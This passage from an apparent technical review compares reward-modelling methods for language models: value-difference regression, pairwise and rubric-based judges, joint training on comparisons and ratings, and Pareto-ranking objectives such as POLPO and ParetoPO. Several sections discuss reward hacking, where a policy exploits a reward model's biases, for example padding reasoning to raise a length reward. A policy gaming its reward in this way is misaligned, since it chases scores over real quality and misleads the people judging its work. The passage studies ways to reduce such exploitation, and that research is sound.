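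A second example favours value-difference regression, so neither method is always better for linear models. A feature present in 1% of prompts raises the reward of every response to those prompts equally. Value regression has to estimate this effect from few examples, while in value-difference regression the effect cancels out. The multipliers are now 50.5 for value regression and 2 for value-difference regression. In both examples, the multipliers apply to a term that shrinks with the square of the number of ratings, so they matter mainly when data are scarce. Without a nuisance, Lee and colleagues' sharpest bounds also give value regression a leading error term at least as small as that of value-difference regression.

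Their simulation shows the change from one regime to the other. It has 200 prompts with 8 responses each, and the true value of a response depends on one coordinate. The sampling policy favours one sign of that coordinate and picks the opposite sign with a probability that the experimenters vary. With no nuisance, value regression had lower regret than value-difference regression in all eight simulated problems at every non-zero setting of this probability. At a setting of 2%, value-difference regression had lower regret once the nuisance was large enough.

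For a test on language, Lee and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses from a small Llama model to each of 1,000 prompts and rated them with three existing reward models. They fitted linear scorers to the Llama model's internal vectors, using 800 prompts for training and 200 for testing. Once each training prompt had at least 64 rated responses, value-difference regression had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

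The ratings may have favored differencing. Developers usually train such reward models on comparisons, which leave the level of the scores on each prompt arbitrary, and subtracting one score from another on the same prompt cancels that level. The advantage was also clear only with many more responses per prompt than the two in an ordinary preference data set.

### What a judge gains from seeing both responses

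Both of Lee and colleagues' methods produce a model that scores one response at a time, so the case for reading two responses together needs separate evidence. A judge that sees both can at least focus on where they differ, and some systems also choose the criteria for each pair.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, tested prompted judges on pairs of responses and on single responses. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote a rubric and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite applied it. Averaged over ten tests, the judge picked the better response 71.3% of the time when it saw both and 42.1% when it scored them separately. When Qwen3-8B both wrote and applied the rubric, the figures were much closer, at 58.9% and 57.3%.

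Ties probably explain much of the larger gap. They also hurt the rounded scores in Fan and colleagues' tests. On IFBench, a set of instruction-following pairs, separate scoring got only 33.6% of the pairs right, while guessing would get half. Accuracy this low makes sense if ties were common and counted as errors.

Jiang and colleagues measured this problem with their own trained judge. When it counted yes-or-no verdicts, it tied on 115 of 444 IFBench pairs and ranked 255 correctly. They then replaced each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", and the judge ranked 315 pairs correctly. It correctly resolved 68 ties and fixed 13 errors, but no longer ranked correctly 21 pairs that it had previously got right. A judge that scores one response at a time can therefore gain some of the apparent benefit of comparing responses if it doesn't round its probabilities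 to yes or no.

Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 261,760 human comparisons. Their pairwise model takes a question and two responses as input and outputs yes or no for whether one response is better. They gave it each pair in both orders to reduce order effects. The table shows the percentage of held-out human choices that each model predicted.

| Test set | One response at a time | Pair, first order | Pair, reverse order | Average of both orders |
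|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompts like the training data | 65.8 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| unfamiliar prompts | 70.9 | 74.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 |

On RewardBench, a public and easier test, the two models were about equally accurate. The pairwise model led by 3.7 points on familiar prompts and 3.5 on unfamiliar ones, so these results are no evidence that comparing helps more on unfamiliar prompts. Its lead on unfamiliar prompts also disappears when the two responses are shown in the reverse order. The models differ in output as well as input, since the pairwise one answers in words and the other gives a number. Xu and colleagues argue that a model pre-trained to write text makes better judgements when it can give them as text.

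They also trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. In the pairwise run, each prompt came with an anchor, a fixed response for comparison, and the reward was the estimated probability that the new response beat it. This policy scored 52.3 overall on the company's internal tests, compared with 50.9 after ordinary PPO. It also did better on six of eight public benchmarks. It scored 55.1% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 52.1% for the PPO policy, but 45.9% on LiveCodeBench's programming tasks, compared with 47.4%.

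Xu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to less reward hacking. The reward is a probability and can't rise above 1, so a response that already beats its anchor easily has little to gain from exploiting the reward model. But the same would be true if a single-response model scored the new response and the anchor separately, and a sigmoid converted the difference into a probability. Their tables include no such run, so the benefit could come from the anchor and the cap on the reward rather than from evaluating the two responses together.

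Using anchors also brought back some of the calibration problem. In tests on a smaller model, Xu and colleagues generated several candidate anchors for each prompt and varied which one they kept. Keeping the best of 30 gave an overall score of 41.7, while taking a single random response gave 39.2. Even keeping the worst of five gave 40.1, which was better than taking one at random. They attribute this to random anchors varying in quality, so that a 70% chance of beating the anchor represents a good response on one prompt and a mediocre one on another.

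An experiment on images comes closer to isolating the effect of comparison. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, train a model that generates video of driving scenes, and they needed a reward model to judge how realistic the vehicles look. They built two versions on the same frozen image encoder. One turns the encoding of each picture into a score and compares the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The other feeds both encodings into a small network in each order, obtaining outputs s₁₂ and s₂₁, and computes

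P(picture 1 is better) = sigmoid((s₁₂ − s₂₁)/2)

Swapping the pictures turns a probability of P into 1 − P, so the choice can't depend on their order. This version chose the better picture in 95% of test pairs, compared with 91% for scoring each picture separately.

*ReinDriveGen* created synthetic labels by making worse pictures, giving the video generator guidance on every second or fourth frame instead of every frame. It then paired pictures of the same vehicle at the same moment. These pairs suit a comparison because whatever the two pictures share can cancel out. The single-picture model was also at a disadvantage because its scores were limited to the range from 0 to 1. The largest possible lead was therefore 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula could never give a probability above about 73%, however obvious the difference. The evidence on training consists of sample pictures from five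 kinds of scene. The vehicles look better after training on pairwise rewards, but the paper does not measure the difference.

### Learning from pairs and scoring singly

Defenders of separate scoring reply that a reward model can be trained on comparisons and still score each response on its own. Bradley–Terry models do this, but they output only a number. A generative judge writes a critique before it gives a score, and preference data contain no correct critiques or scores for it to imitate.

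*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and Jiang and colleagues all solve this by training the judge as a policy with reinforcement learning. The judge evaluates the preferred and rejected responses separately, several times each, and earns a reward when its scores put the preferred response ahead. The methods differ in how they divide that reward among the evaluations.

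Suppose a judge gives the preferred response marks of 9, 7 and 5 (average 7) and the rejected one 8, 6 and 4 (average 6). The table applies each method's rule to these marks.

| Evaluation | Mark | PaTaRM | IRPM | Rubric-ARROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferred response | 9 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| preferred response | 7 | 1.2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| preferred response | 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| rejected response | 8 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
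| rejected response | 6 | 1.2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| rejected response | 4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

PaTaRM compares each mark with the other response's average. It gives a reward of 1.2 if the mark differs from that average in the right direction by up to 2 points, and 1.4 if it differs by more. IRPM compares each mark with every mark of the other response. The version in the table uses the share of correct comparisons as the reward, and another version replaces each win or loss with the Bradley–Terry probability, which is the sigmoid of the difference between the two marks. Rubric-ARROW gives a reward of 1 if a mark is on the right side of the other response's average and 0 otherwise.

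Averaging makes the target steadier. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the marks have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the preferred response's true mark is higher by Δ, an evaluation lands on the right side of the average of n opposing marks with probability

Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

where Φ is the same normal curve as in Rubric Response Theory. If Δ equals σ, this is 76% when the judge evaluates each response once and 83% when it evaluates each eight times.

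The size of the reward may matter too. Jian and colleagues gave a constant reward of 1.3 for any correct margin, and their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They think it learned to produce tiny margins, which noise could easily reverse. A constant reward doesn't always cause a collapse, since Rubric-ARROW's judge also receives one and still improved.

The fairest test of PaTaRM compares it with Bradley–Terry models that Jian and colleagues trained on the same data from the same Qwen3 models. At 8 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model was more accurate on RewardBench (86.3% to 84.3%). PaTaRM did much better (78.7% to 70.3%) on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects small errors and avoids favoring attractive style. The untrained Qwen3 model scored 71.0% on RM-Bench, so Bradley–Terry training slightly lowered its score. The 14-billion-parameter models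 showed the same pattern.

Jian and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses. When a small Qwen3 model wrote the responses, PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and the Bradley–Terry model's picks won 14.7%. When GPT-4o mini wrote them, each reward model's picks won about 59.9%. Reinforcement learning with PaTaRM raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval from 40.1 to 49.2. Training with Skywork, an existing Bradley–Terry model, raised the score to 46.7, but Skywork and PaTaRM had different base models and training data.

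PaTaRM also provides some of the best evidence for pairwise comparison. Jian and colleagues trained the judge only to score single responses, then tested it on two at once. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.3% to 87.0% for the smaller model and from 87.2% to 89.7% for the larger one. The parameters and test pairs were the same, so the gain came from the format, though part of it may again be due to the absence of ties.

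Song and colleagues trained IRPM on about 21,000 human preferences, after dropping pairs in which the annotators saw only a slight difference. They report an average gain of 2.8% over the best earlier generative judges that score responses one at a time. They describe its accuracy on the benchmarks as approaching that of the leading pairwise judges, but don't claim that it fully matches them. They also report that it trained better policies than pairwise judges did, using much less computation.

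Rubric-ARROW learns the criteria as well as the scores. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes a rubric for each prompt, and another judges each response against it. After a short warm-up on labels from GPT-5 mini, training alternates between updating the judge with the rubrics fixed and updating the rubric writer with the judge fixed. The rubric writer is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to rank the preferred response higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition.

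This raised average accuracy over the ten tests from 69.3% after the warm-up to 73.1%. The pairwise Rubric-RM, with the same number of parameters, reached 70.1%. Jiang and colleagues then used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model separately with each of several reward models, and averaged its scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval. Training with Rubric-ARROW raised the average from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.2 for the pairwise judge RM-R1 and 63.0 for Skywork. So a single-response judge can beat pairwise judges of similar size, although the judges compared here also differ in their training data and rubrics.

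### Training on comparisons and ratings together

A developer who has both comparisons and ratings can use them together. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect that a model trained only on winners and losers misses fine differences in quality and has biases that the policy can exploit. Ratings on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity could correct this, but good ratings are expensive, and models trained on them alone tend to be less accurate.

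The reward model has one shared network with two linear outputs. The first gives an overall score and learns from pairs of responses using the Bradley–Terry loss. The second gives a score for each attribute and learns from ratings using a squared error loss. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of label affect the same internal vector. After training, a developer can use the overall score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two.

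To test for reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, then used them on prompts from a different source. In one test they trained a policy with PPO, and in the other they picked the response with the highest reward from up to 405 samples. They used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model to measure whether quality really improved.

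Two earlier defences each failed one of the tests. Separating quality from length led to lower quality under PPO, and continuing to train the reward model on text generation led to lower quality when choosing among many samples. Averaging two separately trained models, one for pairs and one for attributes, worked under PPO but did worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model when choosing among samples, because the attribute model was weak. The jointly trained model did best in both tests. Using only its overall score worked about as well as adding the attribute scores, so the attribute ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving the shared network during training.

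The model that measured quality had itself learned from general human preferences, so these tests can't show whether each attribute improved. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the overall score is enough. Under their assumptions,

mean attribute score ≥ c × overall score − e

for constants c and e that don't depend on the response. A high overall score therefore guarantees a minimum for the average attribute. The theorem assumes that the attribute ratings and the overall preference tend to rise together, which is plausible for helpfulness and correctness. But the guarantee covers only the average, so a response could lose on correctness and make it up on another attribute. A better overall score also raises only the guaranteed minimum, and the actual average can still fall.

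Zhang and colleagues report that adding comparisons also improved the attribute scores, enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. This suggests that comparisons and absolute scores can complement each other, at least as training data.

### What an overall verdict leaves out

An overall verdict doesn't show which criteria decided it, and it only loosely limits their relative weights. Suppose a judge compares two answers about ibuprofen, A and B, and picks B, whose lead in clarity is three times A's lead in accuracy. If the judge adds up weighted marks, a point of accuracy must count for less than three points of clarity. It may have counted for two points, for one, or even for nothing, if the judge never checked the facts.

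More verdicts can narrow this down. If the same judge also prefers an answer that scores one point higher on accuracy and two points lower on clarity, a point of accuracy must be worth between two and three points of clarity. But a developer can work this out only with each response's score on each criterion, which preference data don't record.

Pooling the choices of different raters hides more information. If 60% of raters prefer B, a Bradley–Terry model gives B a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would give the same lead if every rater were unsure and chose B 60% of the time, or if B were clearer and A more accurate, and 60% of raters cared only about clarity and 40% only about accuracy. In the second case, the raters disagree about the exchange rate between clarity and accuracy, and the reward model combines their views into a single rate that none of them holds.

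PaTaRM shares this weakness with other holistic judges, because it leaves the judge to balance the criteria without stated weights. Rubric-ARROW does better here, since its rubric and its verdicts on each criterion show how it reached a score. But its rubric writer is trained only on which response won. A criterion such as brevity can therefore help to earn the reward whenever the preferred response is shorter, even if the raters chose that response for its accuracy.

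Jiang and colleagues give an example of how such criteria can mislead. To judge answers to a question about the difference between birding and bird watching, a rival system wrote criteria for conciseness, organisation and neutral tone. An inaccurate answer met most of them and won, even though the judge had separately marked it as inaccurate. The accurate answer won under Rubric-ARROW's criteria, which focused on answering the question correctly. A developer could ask raters for a separate verdict on each criterion to learn which criteria favoured the winner, but those verdicts would not show how much clarity makes up for a mistake about medicines.

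## The case for Pareto ranking

Supporters of Pareto ranking train the policy only on pairs in which one response dominates the other. They therefore don't have to decide how much clarity makes up for a mistake about medicines, and nobody can dispute a comparison by proposing different positive weights for the criteria.

When the ibuprofen answers are marked only on accuracy and clarity, A and B each dominate C but are incomparable with each other. Marking accuracy out of 50 made A and B swap places in the weighted sum, but it doesn't change these relations. Neither does any other conversion that keeps the marks on each criterion in the same order, such as squaring them. The policy learns to prefer answers like A and B to answers like C, but it doesn't learn a preference between A and B.

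Yamashita and colleagues compare this approach with two common rewards for responses that have to pass several checks. An all-pass reward is 1 if a response passes every check and 0 otherwise. If no response in a group passes every check, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO gets no learning signal. A pass-rate reward is the share of checks that a response passes. It separates partial successes, but it ranks a response that passes any two checks above one that passes only a different check. Dominance also separates partial successes, but it leaves those two responses unordered.

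### From a partial order to a change in the policy

Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO) starts from the list of passes and fails for each response in a group. In the earlier example, where the three programs had results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the only comparison it can learn from is that program 1 is better than program 3.

POLPO then needs a score for each response that depends on the policy, so that training can change it. It borrows one from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

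s_i = β log(π(y_i) / π_ref(y_i))

Here π(y_i) is the probability the current policy gives response i, π_ref(y_i) is the probability under a fixed copy of the policy from before training, and β is a positive constant. The score rises as training makes the response more likely.

The Plackett–Luce model turns these scores into probabilities of complete rankings. It extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to lists. The model fills a ranking from the top, and at each place it picks one of the remaining responses with a probability proportional to w_i = e^(s_i). The probability of the ranking 1, 2, 3 is therefore

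w_1 / (w_1 + w_2 + w_3) × w_2 / (w_2 + w_3)

Suppose that w is 3 for program 1, 2 for program 2 and 1 for program 3. With β = 1, this would mean that the policy is three times as likely as the reference model to write program 1, twice as likely to write program 2 and equally likely to write program 3. Three of the six possible rankings put program 1 ahead of program 3:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
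|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4 |

These probabilities add up to 3/4, the probability that the one established comparison holds. POLPO's loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, here 0.29, so training raises the total without favouring any of the three rankings. The sum also equals w_1/(w_1 + w_3), the Bradley–Terry probability that program 1 ranks above program 3. Program 2 does not appear in this formula, so training does not directly change its score or force it to match either of the others.

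For the ibuprofen answers, the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C are both consistent with the partial order, and their probabilities add up to the probability that C comes last. If all three scores start out equal, the gradient pushes A and B up by 5/12 each and pushes C down by 5/6. If no answer in a group dominates another, every ranking is consistent, so the sum is 1 and the loss is 0.

POLPO avoids listing all 40,320 possible rankings of eight responses by calculating, for each subset of responses still to be placed, the probability of finishing the ranking without contradicting a comparison. There are only 256 subsets. In the coding experiments, computing POLPO's loss instead of GRPO's added less than 0.1% to training time.

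Yamashita and colleagues also tested two simpler ways to learn from the same comparisons. DPO-Pareto averages the ordinary DPO loss over the pairs in which one response dominates the other. For each response that dominates any others, GraphDPO raises the probability of choosing it from a set containing itself and everything it dominates. Both methods treat some events as independent that POLPO treats jointly. For example, if responses A, B and C have equal scores, the probability that C comes last is 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities that A beats C and that B beats C, each 1/2, gives 1/4, which is too low because both comparisons depend on the score of C.

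### A test with many partial solutions

FizzBuzz is a beginner's programming exercise. The program reads a number and returns "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. Yamashita and colleagues built a small policy, not a language model, that fills in three rules, each with a divisor and an output. Each input from 1 to 60 was a separate check. In the largest version, only two of about 5.5 million possible programs pass all 60.

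The experimenters measured how many programs each method had to sample before the policy had a 90% chance of writing a correct one. They trained each method with five random seeds for each of three pairs of divisors: 3 and 5, 3 and 7, and 3 and 11. POLPO reached 90% in every run, after about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. GRPO with the all-pass reward never reached it within the limit of 512,000 programs. With the pass-rate reward, GRPO reached it in three of the five runs for 3 and 5, three for 3 and 7, and one for 3 and 11.

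Counting passed checks can mislead when the divisors are 3 and 11, because 33 is the only input that is a multiple of both. A program with the rules "3 gives Fizz" and "11 gives Buzz" fails only on 33, so it passes 59 checks. A program that starts with "33 gives FizzBuzz" and then handles only the multiples of 3 fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55, so it passes 56. A correct program needs the rule for 33, but the program without it has the higher pass rate. Neither program dominates the other, so ranking by dominance doesn't discourage the rule for 33. After 153,600 programs, the policy trained on pass rates passed 98.07% of checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing input 33, while POLPO had a 99.28% chance of passing it.

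Pareto ranking suits this task well because a program has to pass every check, and no trade-off between checks is acceptable in the end. The ibuprofen question, by contrast, may have no perfect answer, and a policy that has stopped writing answers like C would still have to choose between A and B.

### Results with language models

MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three tests each. APPS has longer problems with varying numbers of tests, and Yamashita and colleagues used its introductory tier. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems on which the policy's program passed every test. The MBPP figures are averages over three training seeds, and the APPS figures come from a single seed. POLPO-Rate uses POLPO's loss but orders responses by pass rate, and GRPO-Pareto uses dominance to set the advantages in GRPO. REINFORCE++ normalises rewards over the whole batch.

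| Method | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 30.00 | 62.40 | 20.50 |
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.47 | 66.53 | 23.60 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 42.47 | 66.60 | 23.30 |
| REINFORCE++, all-pass reward | 40.33 | 64.80 | 24.30 |
| GDPO (normalises each test first) | 36.47 | 66.60 | 23.40 |
| DPO-Pareto | 39.73 | 66.27 | 21.70 |
| GraphDPO | 41.27 | 65.87 | 21.80 |
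| GRPO-Pareto | 40.53 | 66.20 | not tested |
| POLPO-Rate | 42.00 | 67.40 | not tested |
| POLPO | 44.73 | 67.93 | 25.90 |

POLPO has the highest score in each column. Its lead on MBPP is larger than the variation between seeds with the smaller Qwen3 model, but with the larger one it leads POLPO-Rate by 0.53 points, which is less than the standard deviation of POLPO-Rate's scores (2.11). POLPO also did best or tied for best on four outside tests with a Qwen2.5-Coder model trained on a different problem set, AceCode, again with one seed.

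It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the Pareto order. On MBPP, at most about 7% of POLPO's training groups for the smaller model, and 2% for the larger one, contained both pairs of responses with incomparable results and pairs in which one response dominated the other. In nearly all the other groups, either the responses had identical results or dominance put them in the same order as the pass rate. POLPO and POLPO-Rate would therefore have learned from the same comparisons in almost every group.

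GRPO-Pareto tests whether dominance helps without POLPO's loss. It takes the gradient that POLPO would have if all scores were equal and uses it as GRPO's advantages. For the three programs, the advantages are +1/2 for program 1, 0 for program 2 and −1/2 for program 3. The results were no better than with GRPO's ordinary rewards. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the gain appears to need both the Pareto order and the likelihood.

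That conclusion is weaker than it looks. In these runs β was 0.001, so for one response to lead another by 1 in score, its probability relative to the reference model would have to be e^1000 times the other's. POLPO's scores probably stayed close to equal, so its gradient coefficients would be nearly the same as GRPO-Pareto's. But the two methods differed in other ways. GRPO-Pareto clipped its updates and averaged over the tokens in each response, while POLPO summed over them. GRPO-Pareto also used the learning rate chosen for GRPO, while POLPO's was 2.5 times as high for the smaller model and 5 times as high for the larger one. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

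Pareto comparisons helped more clearly when the policy had to follow several instructions at once. IFM5 is a data set of prompts with one to five constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. Over three seeds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with POLPO satisfied every constraint on 61.3% of prompts, compared with 57.1% for GRPO with the pass-rate reward and 56.4% with the all-pass reward. DPO-Pareto reached 61.0%, so POLPO's joint likelihood added almost nothing over DPO-Pareto's separate pairs. GraphDPO reached 59.6%. On MulDimIF, which has up to eight constraints per prompt, the methods were closer: POLPO scored 90.1%, GraphDPO 89.7% and the pass-rate reward 89.1%.

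The MathIF test combines mathematics problems with one to three constraints on how to write the answer. With its thinking mode off, a small Qwen3 model trained with POLPO solved the problem and met every constraint in 21.4% of cases, compared with 20.2% after GRPO with the all-pass reward. The POLPO model met the constraints much more often (81.4% compared with 55.7%) but got the mathematics right less often (26.9% compared with 31.4%). This trade-off between the two models appeared even though every comparison that POLPO learned from was free of trade-offs. How often each kind of improvement appears among the sampled responses can influence the balance between requirements, even if the designer never states an exchange rate.

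### Recovering comparisons from discarded responses

Dominance can also add comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on GD²PO, which calculates an advantage for each reward separately and discards any response whose advantages have opposite signs. In the ibuprofen group, the average is 7.33 for accuracy and 6.67 for clarity. A is above average on accuracy and below average on clarity, and B is the reverse, so GD²PO would discard both. It would keep C, which is below average on both. The policy would learn to avoid C, but training would not directly reinforce either of the better answers.

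GPDPO keeps the filter but adds a loss for each dominance pair that includes a discarded response:

−log sigmoid(β(u(winner) − u(loser)))

Here u is the average change per token in a response's log-probability since the policy sampled it. Only discarded responses receive a gradient from this loss, so A and B would become more likely, with C as a fixed point for comparison. The full objective is the usual loss plus 0.1 times this one.

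The result of comparing two responses doesn't depend on which other responses the policy sampled, but the filter's decision about a response does. When Xu, Chen and colleagues enlarged groups from 4 responses to 64, the filter's decision changed for 16% of the original responses with two rewards and 27% with three. In two-reward training, 23% of the discarded responses made exactly the right tool calls, and 88% dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group.

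Most of these comparisons exist because dominance allows ties on individual rewards. In a training run with one reward for correct tool calls and another for length, one response dominated the other in 52,421 pairs that included a discarded response. The dominant response was better on both rewards in only 6,374 of those pairs. Requiring improvement on both rewards lowered the final accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 64.99% to 63.48%.

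Dominance also ignores how much better the winner is. In 29,229 of the pairs, more than half, the responses had the same correctness reward and the winner was better only on length. The length reward rises with the number of words of reasoning, up to a maximum at 512, so the policy learned from these pairs only to write longer reasoning. GPDPO gives every pair the same weight, whether the winner fixed a wrong tool call or just wrote a few more words. A weighted sum would at least record how much better the winner was.

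On API-Bank, a test of 597 tool-calling questions, GPDPO had the highest accuracy for both model sizes, with either two or three rewards. With two rewards, it led GD²PO by 2.51 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but for Qwen3-4B it led the next best method by only 0.51 points, or about three questions. Every result comes from a single training run. The most relevant comparison is with a variant that kept the pairwise loss but chose winners by the sum of the rewards. This change lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 64.99% to 61.81%, below the 62.48% that GD²PO reached without any added pairs. Another variant, which used dominance to adjust advantages directly, without a pairwise loss, reached 63.82%.

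### Turning ranks into advantages

A partial order doesn't supply the rewards that GRPO needs. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) get numbers by sorting the group into layers. Rank 1 contains every response that no other response dominates. Removing these and repeating the test on the rest gives rank 2, and so on. Their method, ParetoPO, then sets the advantage of response i in rank ρ to

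A_i = (N − ρ + 1) + b(q_i − 0.5)

where N is the number of ranks, b is a constant no greater than 1, and q_i is the response's weighted sum of rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank. The weighted sum can reorder responses within a rank but can't lift one above a better rank.

With b = 1 and equal weights, B gets 2.5, A gets 1.5 and C, alone in rank 2, gets 1. Multiplying accuracy by 5 swaps A's and B's scores. C stays last, but the order of A and B depends on the units, as it did in the plain sum.

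The layers can also rank one program above another when neither dominates. Programs 1 and 2 are in rank 1 because no program dominates them, and program 3 is in rank 2 because program 1 dominates it. Program 2 therefore gets a higher advantage than program 3, even though the two are incomparable and each passes one test. If the policy hadn't sampled program 1, programs 2 and 3 would share a rank. GRPO-Pareto has a similar effect because it places program 2 halfway between the others. POLPO's gradient also has this effect when all scores are equal, but its loss never targets that order.

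ParetoPO trains models that can call a tool, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine, and rewards both correct answers and few calls. Its first stage trains on a weighted sum and increases the reward when the policy finds combinations of accuracy and efficiency that no earlier result dominated. Its second stage uses Pareto sorting. On MATH500, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 80.0% of problems correctly with 0.9 calls on average, compared with 77.8% and 2.1 calls when trained for accuracy alone. Replacing the Pareto ranks with GRPO's usual advantages lowered accuracy to 77.0%, so the ranks seem to help.

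The weights still matter a lot. Weights of 0.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on efficiency gave 71.5% accuracy with 0.6 calls, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gave the highest accuracy, 80.0%. Li and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of weights, which is fair for the three moderate settings they tried, where accuracy stayed between 78.2% and 80.0%.

*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance to choose which samples to learn from. It trains a model that generates images containing written text, and three reward models score the accuracy of the text, the match with the prompt and the look of the image. Training encourages images that no other image dominates and discourages those that dominate no other. The rest get an advantage of 0.

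This works for the ibuprofen answers, where A and B would be in the first set and C in the second. It works less well for the three programs, because program 2 neither dominates another program nor is dominated by one, and so belongs to both sets. Choosing the sets also doesn't determine the size of each advantage. POCA's objective keeps GRPO's formula, which starts with a single reward for each image.

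On an English test of text in images, POCA got 76.5% of sentences right, compared with 72.5% for GRPO on an equally weighted sum of the rewards. But POCA also selects prompts so that training moves from easy to hard. The Pareto sets alone gave 73.8%, so they account for about a third of the gain. Here too, a gain on one criterion came with a loss on another, as the score for visual appeal was slightly lower than with the weighted sum, at 0.2694 against 0.2708.

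### Whether the comparisons run out

Critics of Pareto ranking can object that dominance becomes rare as criteria multiply, since one small loss anywhere is enough to make two responses incomparable. A simple calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose that K criteria are independent of each other and each has continuous marks, so that ties never happen. The chance that one response beats another on all K is (1/2)^K, and it could happen in either direction, so the chance that one of the two dominates the other is

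2 × (1/2)^K = 2^(1−K)

Now suppose that each criterion is a pass/fail check that a response passes half the time. On any one check, a response does at least as well as another in three of the four equally likely outcomes. After subtracting the cases in which the two responses tie on everything, the chance of dominance in either direction is

2[(3/4)^K − (1/2)^K]

A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, which gives these expected numbers of comparisons:

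| Criteria | Dominance with continuous marks | Pairs out of 28 | Dominance with pass/fail checks | Pairs out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14 | 63% | 17.5 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 1.75 | 41% | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 11% | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.00005 | 0.6% | 0.2 |

These figures are only illustrative, because real criteria are rarely independent. A good response tends to pass many checks together. In the FizzBuzz task, the chance of dominance would be one in 16 million if the 60 checks were independent, but one correct rule gives the right output for many inputs, and POLPO found enough comparisons to learn from. Easy checks also make dominance more likely, because they produce ties. If responses pass each of ten independent checks 90% of the time, the chance of dominance rises from 11% to 50%.

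Before training, Yamashita and colleagues found at least one dominance pair in 47.7% of groups of responses on IFM5, 74.8% on MulDimIF and 75.2% on MathIF with thinking on. Pass-rate rewards differed within 47.7%, 74.8% and 75.5% of the same groups. Groups with different results but no dominance made up at most 1.3% of the total. When POLPO had nothing to learn from, the responses had almost always all passed and failed the same checks. In the IFM5 groups that did contain dominance, an average of 42.8 of the 120 pairs showed dominance early in training.

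Dominance pairs can become rarer as the policy improves. On APPS, the share of groups with a dominance pair fell from about 76% to 54% during training, while in the run that used pass rates as rewards, the share of groups whose responses had different pass rates stayed between 69% and 79%. Among groups where at least one response failed something, the share with a dominance pair fell only from 84% to 73%, so part of the overall drop came from groups in which every response passed everything.

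So the objection fails for pass/fail checks on the tasks that Yamashita and colleagues tried, but it is unresolved for long rubrics with graded marks. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues generated have 7 to 20 items, while GPDPO, ParetoPO and POCA use only two or three rewards. Xu, Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and attribute it to a lack of suitable benchmarks.

A language-model judge would add noise. If one response is better on all six criteria of a rubric, and the judge orders each criterion correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, its scores would show dominance in only 53% of cases. Reversing the dominance would take six mistakes at once, a one-in-a-million chance, so noise on such a pair is far more likely to remove the true comparison than to create a false one. Rounding the scores would restore some comparisons by producing ties, but it would also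 hide small losses, and a designer would have to decide which losses are small enough to ignore.

The methods behave differently when few responses dominate others. With ten independent continuous criteria, each response in a group of eight has a better than 99% chance of not being dominated by any other. POLPO would then have almost nothing to learn from. ParetoPO would put nearly every response in rank 1 and order them by the weighted sum. POCA would keep nearly every image as both an example to encourage and an example to avoid.

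### One policy or a whole front

Researchers also use Pareto dominance to compare whole policies by their average reward on each criterion. The policies that no achievable policy dominates form the Pareto front, and some developers train a family of policies spread along it. A user who wants accuracy above all could then choose a different policy from a user who wants clear and simple advice.

Li and colleagues describe two ways to build such a family. A developer can train a separate policy for each set of weights, or train one policy that takes the weights as part of its input. Weighted sums may miss part of the front. Suppose three policies have average marks for accuracy and clarity of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None dominates another, but no choice of weights would rank the balanced policy first. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the better of the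 two extreme policies scores at least 5.

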